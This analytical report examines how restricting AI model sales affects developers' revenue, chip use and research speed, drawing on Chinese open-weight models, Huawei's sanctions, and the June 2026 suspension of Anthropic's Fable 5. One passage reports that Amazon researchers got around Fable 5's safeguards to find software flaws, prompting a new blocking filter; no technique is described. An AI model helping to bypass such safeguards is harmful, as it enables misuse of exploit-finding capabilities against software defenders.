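- **Anysphere** built Composer 2, the main model that it sells under its own name, on a model from Moonshot. The public learned of this only when an outside developer recognised it.

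According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees also found that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models, and that the best American open-weight model came tenth in a recent ranking, behind six Chinese ones. The chairs say this is because Chinese models are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones.

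This shows that large American companies use Chinese models for real work, but it is weaker evidence of how widespread the practice is. The committees chose the three companies as examples. Download counts include every test and automated copy, yet a download that serves millions of people counts only once. DoorDash's $5,000 threshold is also low for a company of its size.

The chairs made twelve recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the main ones: an American programme to build open-weight models, a standard for recording where models come from, an "AI bill of materials" telling buyers which models a product contains, regular testing of Chinese models, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. These measures fall well short of closing the American market, since the ban would leave most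 private companies still free to use Chinese models.

Developers would lose very little revenue today even if their downloaded models were banned completely. Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash both told the committees they had paid Chinese developers nothing. Companies that run the models on rented American servers pay the servers' owners. A ban would mainly hurt the users. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months, although it could switch most of its other uses almost at once.

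Paid access is different because customers send requests to the developer's own service and pay for each one. MiniMax earned 60.8% of its first-half revenue outside mainland China. It doesn't publish the American share, which can't be larger than that. At MiniMax's average margin, losing all of its foreign customers would have removed about $13 million that could have gone to research, or 4% of what it spent. At August's pace of sales, with the same foreign share and margin, the loss would be about 15%. An American ban alone would cost MiniMax less in either case, because it also sells to many other countries.

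A ban would cost Chinese developers more if they found a way to charge for their open-weight models. Goldman Sachs expects that developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai could charge cloud companies to host the models, an approach that *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* (Dina, 2026) calls "paid weights". Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, according to the House chairs. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes the long-term viability of such strategies as uncertain.

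Investors may already be counting on that income. At the end of August, Z.ai's shares were worth HK$556 billion, about 45 times its run-rate revenue, compared with roughly 20 times for Anthropic in November. Investors who paid that much must expect years of rapid growth, presumably some of it abroad. If an American ban lowered those expectations, Z.ai could lose far more money in its next share sale than from lost customers. DeepSeek would be less exposed, because its founder and state-backed investors may keep funding it for reasons other than profit.

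### Money or chips

Liang told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that money had never been a problem for DeepSeek, but the American embargo on advanced chips was. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines used to make them. If a shortage of chips is what limits a developer's research, taking away some of its income has little effect, because it couldn't have spent that money on the chips it needed.

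There is good evidence that limited access to chips is holding back Chinese research. DeepSeek's researchers wrote in December 2025 that their V3.2 model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because they had trained it with less compute. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, and had gone back to Nvidia's. Neil Shah, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told Gordon that Chinese developers are "not on the cutting edge because of the export controls", although they have their own chips and software.

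Money can probably buy a Chinese developer some extra compute, but at a high price. DeepSeek raised more than $23 billion within six months, and Liang would hardly have given up part of the company if money were no use. A Chinese developer can buy more of the slower domestic chips, rent American ones in other countries where the rules allow it, or hire engineers to get more out of the chips it has. Z.ai uses a growing number of domestic chips to serve customers, and MiniMax expects to open a large cluster of them soon. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes China as constrained "to some extent" by the chip controls, which seems about right.

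Serving customers can slow research at a company that is short of chips. Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen team, said in January 2026 that OpenAI put huge amounts of compute into its next generation of models, while his own team used most of its compute to meet customer demand. A ban on foreign sales would reduce such a developer's income but free up chips for research, and the developer might well value the chips more than the lost income.

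### Huawei after 2019

American policy towards Huawei is the best-documented case of a government trying to hold back a technology company. Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment and then one of the world's largest phone makers, lost both customers and supplies, and its accounts show roughly how much each loss cost.

The US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, so American companies needed a licence to sell it chips, software or other technology. Huawei could still have its own chip designs made abroad, mostly by TSMC in Taiwan. In May 2020 the department required a licence for those chips too if the factory used American equipment, as all advanced factories do. In August it extended the rule to almost any chip made with American tools, whoever had designed it. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in mid-September 2020.

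Several governments restricted purchases of Huawei equipment. A 2018 American law barred federal agencies from buying it, and in 2020 American regulators stopped telephone companies from spending federal subsidies on it. Britain and Sweden excluded Huawei from their 5G networks the same year. Huawei had never sold much in the United States, where a House committee warned against its equipment in 2012. But small rural telephone companies bought enough of it that Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment.

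| In billions of yuan | Revenue | Research and development | Research as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 721 | 102 | 14% |
| 2019 | 859 | 132 | 15% |
| 2020 | 891 | 142 | 16% |
| 2021 | 637 | 143 | 22% |
| 2022 | 642 | 161 | 25% |
| 2023 | 704 | 165 | 23% |
| 2024 | 862 | 180 | 21% |
| 2025 | 881 | 192 | 22% |
| First half of 2026 | 468 | 121 | 26% |

The yearly figures come from Huawei's annual reports, and the last row from Xinhua's *Huawei's H1 revenue up 9.55 pct amid rising R&D spending* (2026). Revenue fell by 29% in 2021 and hadn't quite recovered by 2025. Research spending never fell, because Huawei devoted a much larger share of its revenue to it, with help from the sale of its budget phone brand, Honor. More expensive components and higher research spending cut Huawei's profit by 36% in the first half of 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei H1 profit drop quickens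 to 36 per cent* (2026).

The restrictions probably slowed the growth of Huawei's research spending. Spending rose by 13% in 2018 and 30% in 2019, then by 8% in 2020 and less than 1% in 2021. If it had grown by 13% a year after 2019, Huawei would have spent about 168 billion yuan in 2021 instead of 143 billion. That figure is a guess, because even without the restrictions, phone sales were unlikely to keep growing as fast as they had.

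Most of the damage to revenue came from the loss of supplies. Sales of phones and other consumer devices halved in 2021, from 483 billion yuan to 243 billion, which accounts for about 94% of the company's decline. Phones need the most advanced chips, and Huawei could no longer get them. Part of the fall came from the sale of Honor, which Huawei sold because it couldn't get enough chips for it. Sales to telephone companies, the business that foreign 5G bans targeted, fell by only 7%. Even the loss of foreign phone buyers was partly caused by lost supplies, because Google could no longer provide its apps for new Huawei phones and few people in Europe wanted a phone without them.

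Huawei had money, but its products were still delayed. In October 2020 it launched a phone with a 5G chip of its own design, which TSMC made with what the industry calls a 5-nanometre process (smaller numbers generally mean more transistors in the same area). Its next flagship phone, in July 2021, could use only the older 4G networks. Huawei didn't sell another phone with a new 5G chip of its own until August 2023, and the Chinese factory that made that chip used an older, 7-nanometre process. The research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei phone from late 2025 and found that its chip still packed transistors less densely than the 5-nanometre chips that TSMC and Samsung make, and so less densely than the chip in Huawei's own 2020 phone.

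Huawei also spent much of its research money on replacing things it used to buy. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in 2023 that its engineers had replaced more than 13,000 components and redesigned more than 4,000 circuit boards in three years. A company can spend more on research every year and still fall behind if the money goes into this kind of replacement.

A ban on selling Chinese AI models in America would resemble the part of the Huawei policy that hurt the company least, while the existing chip controls on China resemble the part that hurt it most. The comparison is imperfect because Huawei had a huge home market, decades of past profits and no outside shareholders to demand dividends. A young AI developer that lost a quarter of its revenue would find it harder to keep paying for research. An AI developer also can't lose as much as Huawei did from one missing part, because slower chips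 only make training longer and more expensive, whereas a phone without a 5G chip can't use 5G at all.

### What export controls cost the sellers

A government that cuts off a foreign company also takes a customer away from its own companies. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. They compared the suppliers' share prices around each announcement with the prices they would have expected from the wider market's movements. The average supplier lost about $857 million in market value, and together the suppliers lost about $130 billion. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell afterwards.

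The suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that the controls didn't cover, presumably because they feared the controls would be extended to those customers or found it too difficult to tell which ones were covered. The paper found no sign that the suppliers made up for this with new customers at home or in friendly countries. Similarly, in June 2026, Anthropic responded to the order about foreign users by suspending both models for everyone.

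The $130 billion measures investors' expectations, which can be wrong, and it is small compared with what American chip companies have since gained from the AI boom. Still, chip suppliers also fund their research with money from customers, so export controls on chips can slow the country that imposes them as well as its rival.

### Do countries that lose access build their own?

Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, argued in June 2026 that restricting access produces new competitors. He said China made slow progress in chipmaking for decades, but its efforts "kicked into high gear" once the United States limited its access. American efforts to find other sources of rare earth metals also sped up when China threatened to cut off supplies. Ng expected other countries to react to the order against Anthropic's models by investing in AI that nobody else could switch off.

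The first reactions fit that prediction. A few days after the order, Sung Kim, who founded the South Korean AI company Upstage, said the country had to become as self-reliant as it could. South Korea was already running a state-backed competition to develop Korean models. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told Gordon that governments and companies would explore models from outside the United States, naming France's Mistral, Canada's Cohere and the better Chinese open-weight models.

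Building an alternative would be hard. Ng acknowledged that training frontier models "is not easy" and left open how well other countries would do. Anthropic alone expects to pay about $70 billion for compute in the year to September 2027. Few governments spend that much on all their research, and most would have to buy the chips from American companies, which would bring back the dependence they were trying to escape. Most could more realistically use a model that someone else has already trained. Chinese developers would gain users from that, but they would earn little from downloaded models.

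China's chip industry is the strongest evidence for Ng's argument, but it also shows how long substitution takes. Making the most advanced chips requires machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and China has never been able to buy one. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a working prototype, and that people close to the project thought it could realistically produce usable chips in 2030, eleven years after Huawei was put on the Entity List.

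It is also hard to know how much of this effort the restrictions caused. China set up its national chip fund in 2014, five years before the action against Huawei, because its leaders already disliked relying on foreign chips. The restrictions gave Chinese companies a new reason to buy domestic chips they had thought too slow or unreliable, and those purchases now help pay for better ones. If a country lost access to American AI models, its own developers would gain customers in the same way, but they would still need chips.

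## What happens to the chips when a developer serves fewer customers

At any moment, a developer's compute has three parts:

*total compute = research compute + serving compute + idle capacity*

When a restriction reduces sales, the developer must either use the chips that served those customers for research or leave them idle. A developer that is short of chips will use most of the freed ones for research, so the restriction can speed up its research until lost revenue limits how many new chips it can buy.

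Developers already have to choose between using chips to serve customers and using them for research. In July 2026, Anthropic let subscribers use only half of their weekly allowance on its new model, Fable 5, and repeatedly postponed removing the model from their plans. Willison (2026) wrote that the original reason was a shortage of compute. Anthropic wanted to know how much demand and capacity it would have before promising to keep the model cheap.

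### How much compute a ban would free

If a developer stops serving customers, its research can gain at most the compute that was serving them. Downing reported an estimate that serving customers took less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026. If the rest went to research, ending all sales would have raised research compute by at most half.

| | Research compute | Serving compute | Largest possible gain for research |
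|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $2 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 66% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | about $6 billion or more | about $3 billion or less | 50% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

The OpenAI figures and the 2025 Anthropic figures are estimates by Epoch AI. The OpenAI figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the company has grown so much since 2024. Spending is also an imperfect measure of chip time, because a developer may pay much more for some chips than for others.

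Z.ai's customers used so few of its chips in early 2025 that losing those customers would have freed almost no compute for development. Alibaba's Qwen team said it spent most of its compute on customers, so losing them would have freed much more.

### When the gain turns into a loss

Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 70 for research and 30 for customers. If a government bans all its sales, its research compute can rise from 70 to 100, a 43% increase. But if its research compute was already tripling every year, it would have reached 100 in about four months without the ban.

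Actual growth rates are similar. Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on compute triples each year. At Anthropic's fourfold rate, the same gain equals about three months of growth.

Research speeds up by less than 43%, because the developer has more chips but no more researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

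*software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45*

If labour stays the same, 43% more research compute makes progress about 17% faster. A restriction that stops a fifth of sales would free 6 units of compute instead of 30, and research would go about 4% faster. Both estimates are rough because the exponents are assumptions.

The gain lasts only while the developer can keep adding chips. Suppose the chips it has already ordered keep arriving for six months after the ban, and it then can't afford any more:

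| Months after the ban | Research compute without the ban | Research compute with the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 100 |
| 6 | 121 | 173 |
| 12 | 210 | 173 |
| 18 | 364 | 173 |
| 24 | 630 | 173 |

The gain turns into a loss after about ten months, which is six months of deliveries plus the four months of growth that the ban brought forward. The developer's cumulative use of research compute since the ban began stays above the no-ban level for about 16 months, because it did more research early on. After two years, it has little more than a quarter of the research compute it would otherwise have had.

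If the developer has savings, the loss comes later. Suppose its compute doubles every year under the ban instead of tripling. If deliveries don't pause, its research compute then stays above its original path for ten to eleven months.

Anthropic has enough savings to cover about two years of payments on the chips it has already ordered, but those orders would expand its compute much more slowly than its recent fourfold yearly growth. Under a total ban, its research compute would probably fall behind its original path before the money ran out.

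A small loss of revenue might not reduce chip orders. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, argues from Anthropic's example that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on the growth of frontier compute. If so, Anthropic could lose some income and still buy nearly every chip it could get.

That argument is weaker for a total ban. Investors and lenders have been financing companies whose sales are growing extremely fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) puts the combined run-rate revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. A developer with no sales and no prospect of any would find it much harder to borrow.

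### What limits the switch

Chips that are good for serving customers are not always good for training. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results over a fast network. Serving takes only enough connected chips to hold one copy of the model, so a developer can spread the work across many sites and types of chip. Some of the chips a ban frees may therefore be of little use for a large training run.

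Chips have also improved faster at running models than at raw calculation. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

But a lot of research now consists of running models. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. Chips suited to serving can generate those attempts. They can also run AI agents that write code and carry out experiments.

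Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that AI-driven research used about 12% of the company's AI research compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). In the example above, 12% of research compute is 8.4 units. Adding the 30 units freed by the ban would allow more than four times as much AI-driven research. The additional agents would add labour as well as compute, so research might speed up by more than 17%, provided they had useful work to do.

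Switching chips from serving customers to developing models also requires suitable software. Anthropic has built a system that assigns work to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD across several cloud providers. The company said in its prospectus that this took "years of significant investment", Forlini reported. A developer without such a system would take longer to put the freed chips to use.

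A developer's contracts can affect whether losing customers frees chips for its own research. If it has to pay for chips whether it uses them or not, using them for research costs almost nothing extra. But Anthropic also sells its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and losing those sales may free chips for the cloud companies instead. A partial restriction would also leave Anthropic with existing customers to serve. According to Sacra, Anthropic had yet to deliver $13.8 billion of services under signed contracts at the end of September 2026.

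Demand also varies during the day. A developer whose customers use 30 units on average might need 50 at the busiest hour. It can use the spare chips for research when demand is low, but only for work it can interrupt. Anthropic charges less for requests that can wait, which moves some demand away from busy periods. A ban would remove the peaks, so research could use those chips all day.

### How SpaceX came to rent chips to a competitor

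In May 2026, Elon Musk's SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all the compute at Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, even though SpaceX owns Anthropic's competitor xAI. Anthropic said the site had more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. By June the deal also covered part of a newer site, Colossus II. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the expanded deal was for about 325,000 chips at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029.

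SpaceX had chips to spare because it had trouble using Colossus 1 for its own models. The site had an ageing network and a mixture of chip generations, and SpaceX ran into delays connecting it to two other sites more than ten miles away. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites Bloomberg for this account. SpaceX moved Grok's training to Colossus II and left much of the older site idle, according to Huxiu's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026).

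SpaceX also expected to have many more chips soon. ifeng's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026) reports that Musk planned to have more than a million running at Colossus II by the end of 2026. SpaceX described the lease in its prospectus as a way to earn money from unused capacity.

SpaceX kept the option of taking the chips back from Anthropic. Musk wrote that the lease was for 180 days, with 90 days' notice on either side, and that SpaceX had asked for the short term. In June, SpaceX told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". SpaceX had a reason to say this, because it was arguing that it didn't depend on Anthropic and so didn't have to publish the contracts.

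Later deals suggest the statement was true. In June, Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips from October. The AI start-up Reflection AI agreed to pay $150 million a month until 2029 (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). In September, SpaceX signed another customer, which it didn't name, for $1.11 billion a month from December (The News International, *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer*). Anthropic also rented more chips, and by October it had agreed to pay about two and a half times as much a month as in June.

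At the June price, Anthropic was paying about $3,850 a month for each chip, or a little over $5 an hour. A restricted developer with spare chips might get a similar rent if its contracts allowed it to rent them out. It would keep a chip for research only if it valued an hour of research on it at more than the rent. Most frontier developers probably would value it that highly, since they rent chips at such prices for their own use. SpaceX, however, rented out Colossus 1 because its own researchers couldn't make good use of it.

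The lease shows that a developer can quickly lease out idle chips when compute is scarce, even if the obvious customer is a competitor. It is weaker evidence about commercial restrictions, since nobody had stopped xAI from selling Grok.

### Who gets the chips that a developer gives up

In the short run, the supply of chips is nearly fixed, because chip factories and data centres take years to build. If one developer gives up its chips, someone else can use them. A restricted developer would probably give up its most expensive chips first, such as those Anthropic rented at short notice in the third quarter of 2026. Competitors that need chips quickly would then have more to choose from and might pay less.

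The gain to any one competitor may be small. Suppose Alder, the restricted company from the earlier example, gives up 20 units of compute. Its competitor Birch rents 7 of them, and companies outside frontier AI take the rest. If Birch already uses 70 units for research and adds all 7, its research compute rises by 10%, which speeds up its research by about 4% according to Greenblatt's equation.

Alder's customers could have a larger effect, in the opposite direction. Suppose both companies use 70 units for research and 30 for customers, and a ban moves all of Alder's customers to Birch. Alder now has 100 units for research. If Birch serves them all with its existing chips, it has only 40 left for research. The ban has sped up Alder's research and slowed Birch's, although Birch will later have the revenue to buy more chips and Alder won't.

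Birch could avoid much of that loss by raising its prices, limiting use or renting more chips. It might also have some spare capacity. While Anthropic was rationing Fable 5 in July 2026, OpenAI temporarily removed one of the usage limits on its paid plans and was winning users, according to Willison.

In the long run, fewer orders mean fewer chips. Suppose a developer that buys a tenth of the world's new AI chips stops buying, nobody takes its place, and the chip industry eventually produces a tenth less than planned. The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. At that rate, output would reach any given level about six weeks later than planned. The delay would be shorter if other buyers took up some of the orders.

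Fewer orders may at first make chips cheaper. A chip factory is expensive to build, so its owner will usually keep it running even if prices fall. Google and Meta, which can pay for chips with advertising income, could then buy more with the same money. They would have fewer chips to buy only later, after manufacturers had built fewer new factories.

The long run may arrive soon. Emberson estimated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continues, about 70% of the capacity in use a year from now will come from chips not yet installed, and the chips that a restriction frees today will soon be a small part of the total.

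If every frontier developer were banned from selling, customers would have no other frontier developer to move to, and each developer could put its serving chips into research. This might speed up frontier development overall in the short run. Later, developers that relied on sales would order far fewer chips, and progress would depend more on companies with other sources of income.

### Using a model instead of selling it

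A developer may choose to sell less even if nobody forces it to. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that the best choice depends on the developer's lead. A developer with a long lead can sell access to its model at a high price. If several developers are about even, competition lowers model prices, and a developer earns more from products built on the models. A developer with a narrow lead might do best by keeping its newest model private and using it to build products that competitors can't match.

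Withholding the best models would "likely demolish" what developers earn from selling access to them, according to Big Technology, just as those developers need to impress stock market investors. Developers can also lose customers by building their own products. The legal software company Spellbook moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product, according to a Forbes report cited by Sacra. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has rejected withholding the best models, saying "I want to put that in everyone's hands."

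A developer could also keep a model to itself to speed up its own research, which Mowshowitz sees as the core of Anthropic's business plan. Anthropic already gives up some sales so that its employees can use its models.

For now, selling usually pays for more research than it displaces. Each dollar that Anthropic spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026 brought in more than five dollars of revenue. Suppose a developer spends all five dollars on research compute a year later, when its research budget is three times as large. Five dollars is then the same share of the budget as $1.67 was a year earlier, so selling did more for research than using the original dollar's worth of chips for research would have.

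Selling loses this advantage if the revenue takes more than about 18 months to become working chips, or about ten months if only half of the revenue reaches research. The calculation also depends on the developer being able to buy more chips at today's prices. Using existing chips for research becomes more attractive when chips are so scarce that extra money buys few of them, or when a few months' lead is very valuable, for example because each new model greatly speeds up work on the next.

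A restriction on sales would do little to slow a developer that already keeps its best model for research. Proposals to cap research compute target that research directly. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which research on making models more capable falls from 66% of a developer's compute to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%.

Developers can also use a new model internally for a few months before selling it. Waiting much longer would be expensive for Anthropic, because most of its revenue comes from its newest models. If competitors released something better in the meantime, its customers would have little reason to wait.

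## Where customers go when a developer is restricted

Some of the money that a restricted developer loses may go to its competitors. The share that goes to a given competitor, called diversion, determines how much the restriction helps pay for that competitor's research.

Take Alder and Birch again. Customers would have spent $100 million this month on Alder's newest model, but a government bars Alder from selling it. The customers might respond like this:

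| What customers do with the $100 million | Amount |
|---|---|
| Spend it on Alder's older models | $55 million |
| Spend it with Birch | $20 million |
| Spend it with other competitors | $10 million |
| Don't spend it on AI | $15 million |

Alder loses only $45 million, because $55 million still comes to it. Birch gets $20 million of that loss, so diversion to Birch is 44%.

A ban on all of Alder's models would help Birch more, because customers couldn't switch to the older ones. If they divided the $55 million among the remaining options in the same proportions, Birch would get about $44 million in total.

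Customers can also move a lot of work to a competitor without adding much to its revenue. If work that cost $20 million at Alder costs a tenth as much at Birch, Birch gets $2 million, and the customers keep the other $18 million or spend it on more AI.

The US government restricted Anthropic in both of these ways in 2026. In June it restricted two new models for less than three weeks, but customers could still buy the older ones. In March it began excluding all of Anthropic's models from military work.

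### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable 5 had strong safeguards, and anyone could buy it. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners who defend computer systems. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 4.8, released in late May, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*.

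On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using the two models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed on sale, as it told customers the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

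The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic replied that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. It still trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before, and Anthropic sends these to Opus 4.8 instead.

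On June 26 the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the order. In return, Anthropic promised to watch for security problems, tell the government about malicious use and help write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Fable 5 went back on sale on July 1.

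Most customers who lost Fable 5 in June couldn't immediately replace it with OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.6, because the White House had asked OpenAI to delay its broad release. Sam Altman objected to the government "picking winners and losers", but OpenAI agreed to release the model in stages. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes a preview that the government required, whereas Axios describes a request. The delay was short, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 more widely in July.

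### What customers did on OpenRouter

OpenRouter is a service that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one account, so they can change models easily. It publishes how much text each model handles, which makes it one of the few places where outsiders can watch customers move from day to day. *Quantitative Analysis* used this data to work out each AI company's share of the tokens that customers sent to models in June:

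| | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Z.ai (GLM-5.2 only) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |

*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that Anthropic lost 3.1 percentage points, mostly to Z.ai's GLM models, which rose from zero to 6.7%, but both figures are too high.

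Anthropic's 20.7% share comes from the week it launched Fable 5. From the week before the launch to the end of June, its share fell by only 1.5 points. OpenRouter's total weekly traffic grew from about 24 trillion tokens to 32 trillion over the same period, so Anthropic's traffic rose from about 4.6 trillion tokens to 5.6 trillion, even without Fable 5.

The table counts only the new GLM-5.2, but customers were already sending about 63 billion tokens a day to its predecessor, GLM-5.1. Counting both models, Z.ai's share still grew a lot in two weeks, from a little under 2% to about 7%.

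The daily figures suggest that GLM gained traffic more because of its new model than because of the order. In the three days after Anthropic switched Fable 5 off, GLM traffic was below its usual level, and on June 15 it was still only 50 billion tokens. It jumped to 262 billion the next day, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, and reached 600 billion the day after. DeepSeek, which the order didn't apply to, lost 6.8 points of share over the month, more than four times as much as Anthropic. Z.ai would probably have taken much of this traffic even if Fable 5 had stayed on sale.

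Customers were also moving to cheaper models before June. The company card issuer Ramp reported in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* that platforms offering cheap open models were already among the fastest-growing sellers in its spending data. The order may have persuaded some people to try GLM-5.2 sooner. The analyst Poe Zhao expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement", meaning that developers would send only some of their work to GLM-5.2.

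OpenRouter's users are unlike most of Anthropic's customers. OpenAI handled less than 5% of OpenRouter's traffic in June, but 39.5% of the American businesses in Ramp's data paid OpenAI that month. *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, by Ramp, found that only 5.8% of businesses that buy AI used platforms like OpenRouter. Businesses that used them spent a median of $248 per employee on AI in June, compared with about $11 for all businesses that buy AI. They also find it easy to switch, and 93.2% of them also paid Anthropic directly.

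The amounts of money were also small. At Opus 4.8's price of $5 per million input tokens, Anthropic's traffic on OpenRouter in late June would have cost about $28 million a week, plus charges for output tokens. Anthropic's total revenue averaged about $890 million a week that quarter. GLM-5.2 costs about a tenth as much as Fable 5, so its input tokens would have brought in only about $2 million a week. Z.ai may not have received all of that, because other companies can also host the open-weight model.

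### What businesses paid for

Ramp's own data covers a broader group of companies and shows no sign that they left Anthropic. In June, the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 points to 42.4%, while OpenAI's share fell by 0.1 points. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* puts Anthropic at 43.5% and OpenAI at 39.7% in July. xAI grew almost as fast as Anthropic that month, but only 4% of businesses paid it.

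A business counts as a customer in these figures whether it spends $20 or $2 million, so a company that halved its spending on Anthropic in June would not have changed the result.

Another payment-card company, Slash, measures spending instead. According to its *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026*, Anthropic's share of its customers' AI spending rose from 47.6% in June to 67.9% in July, while OpenAI's fell from 49.9% to 30.0%. Total AI spending roughly doubled, so spending on Anthropic about tripled and spending on OpenAI rose by about a quarter.

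This is consistent with the order holding back Anthropic's sales in June and sales recovering in July. But Slash's data is noisy, because a few large bills can change the monthly totals. Its customers' total AI spending fell by 39% between May and June, far too much to attribute to the loss of a model that had been on sale for three days.

The most direct evidence is a Financial Times article, *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026). Anthropic's revenue growth "took a hit in June", largely because of the order, but then recovered. Its run-rate revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July.

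OpenAI's run-rate revenue rose by 35% between the start of July and late August, to more than $40 billion. Fable 5 came back at the start of July, so this increase doesn't show that the order moved revenue from Anthropic to OpenAI. People familiar with OpenAI's finances credited the launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's run rate grew by about $10 billion, while Anthropic's grew by $18 billion between May and July. The two companies may measure revenue differently, as Axios notes in *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO*, but both were clearly growing quickly. OpenAI could have gained all of this revenue without taking any customers from Anthropic.

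Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter isn't good evidence of diversion either. The whole suspension fell in the second quarter. If it reduced sales in June, it lowered the starting point for the third quarter and made growth look faster.

### Why Fable 5 sold slowly when it returned

A month after its return, Fable 5 accounted for 11.4% of business spending on Anthropic's models in Ramp's data. Willison (2026), in a blog post about Hammond's article, quotes another breakdown from Ramp, in which Fable 5's share for July was 8.0% and Opus 4.8's was 28.0%. OpenAI's most advanced model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for 23% of spending on OpenAI's models.

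Ramp blames Fable 5's price. GPT-5.6 Sol cost half as much, and many businesses apparently found that cheaper models could do what they needed. Anthropic released Opus 5, a smaller and cheaper model, on July 24, and by late August businesses were spending more on it than on Fable 5. Analysts and investors told Hammond that customers now cared more about price and performance than about whether the government might block Fable 5 again.

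The order may still have made Fable 5 less attractive, mainly because the new filter blocked more of customers' ordinary coding work. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's chief economist, also blamed data-retention rules, which Hammond's article attributes to the Trump administration. But on June 12 Anthropic described keeping customers' Fable data for 30 days as its own policy, introduced to help catch misuse. If these are the same rules, they would have put off some customers even without the order.

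These numbers allow a rough estimate of the sales Anthropic lost because of the suspension. If its run-rate revenue in June was halfway between the May and July figures, it sold about $153 million of AI a day, or $2.8 billion over 18 days. If Fable 5 would have made up 11.4% of that, Anthropic lost about $315 million in sales. If Fable 5 would have been as popular with Anthropic's customers as GPT-5.6 Sol was with OpenAI's, the loss was about $635 million.

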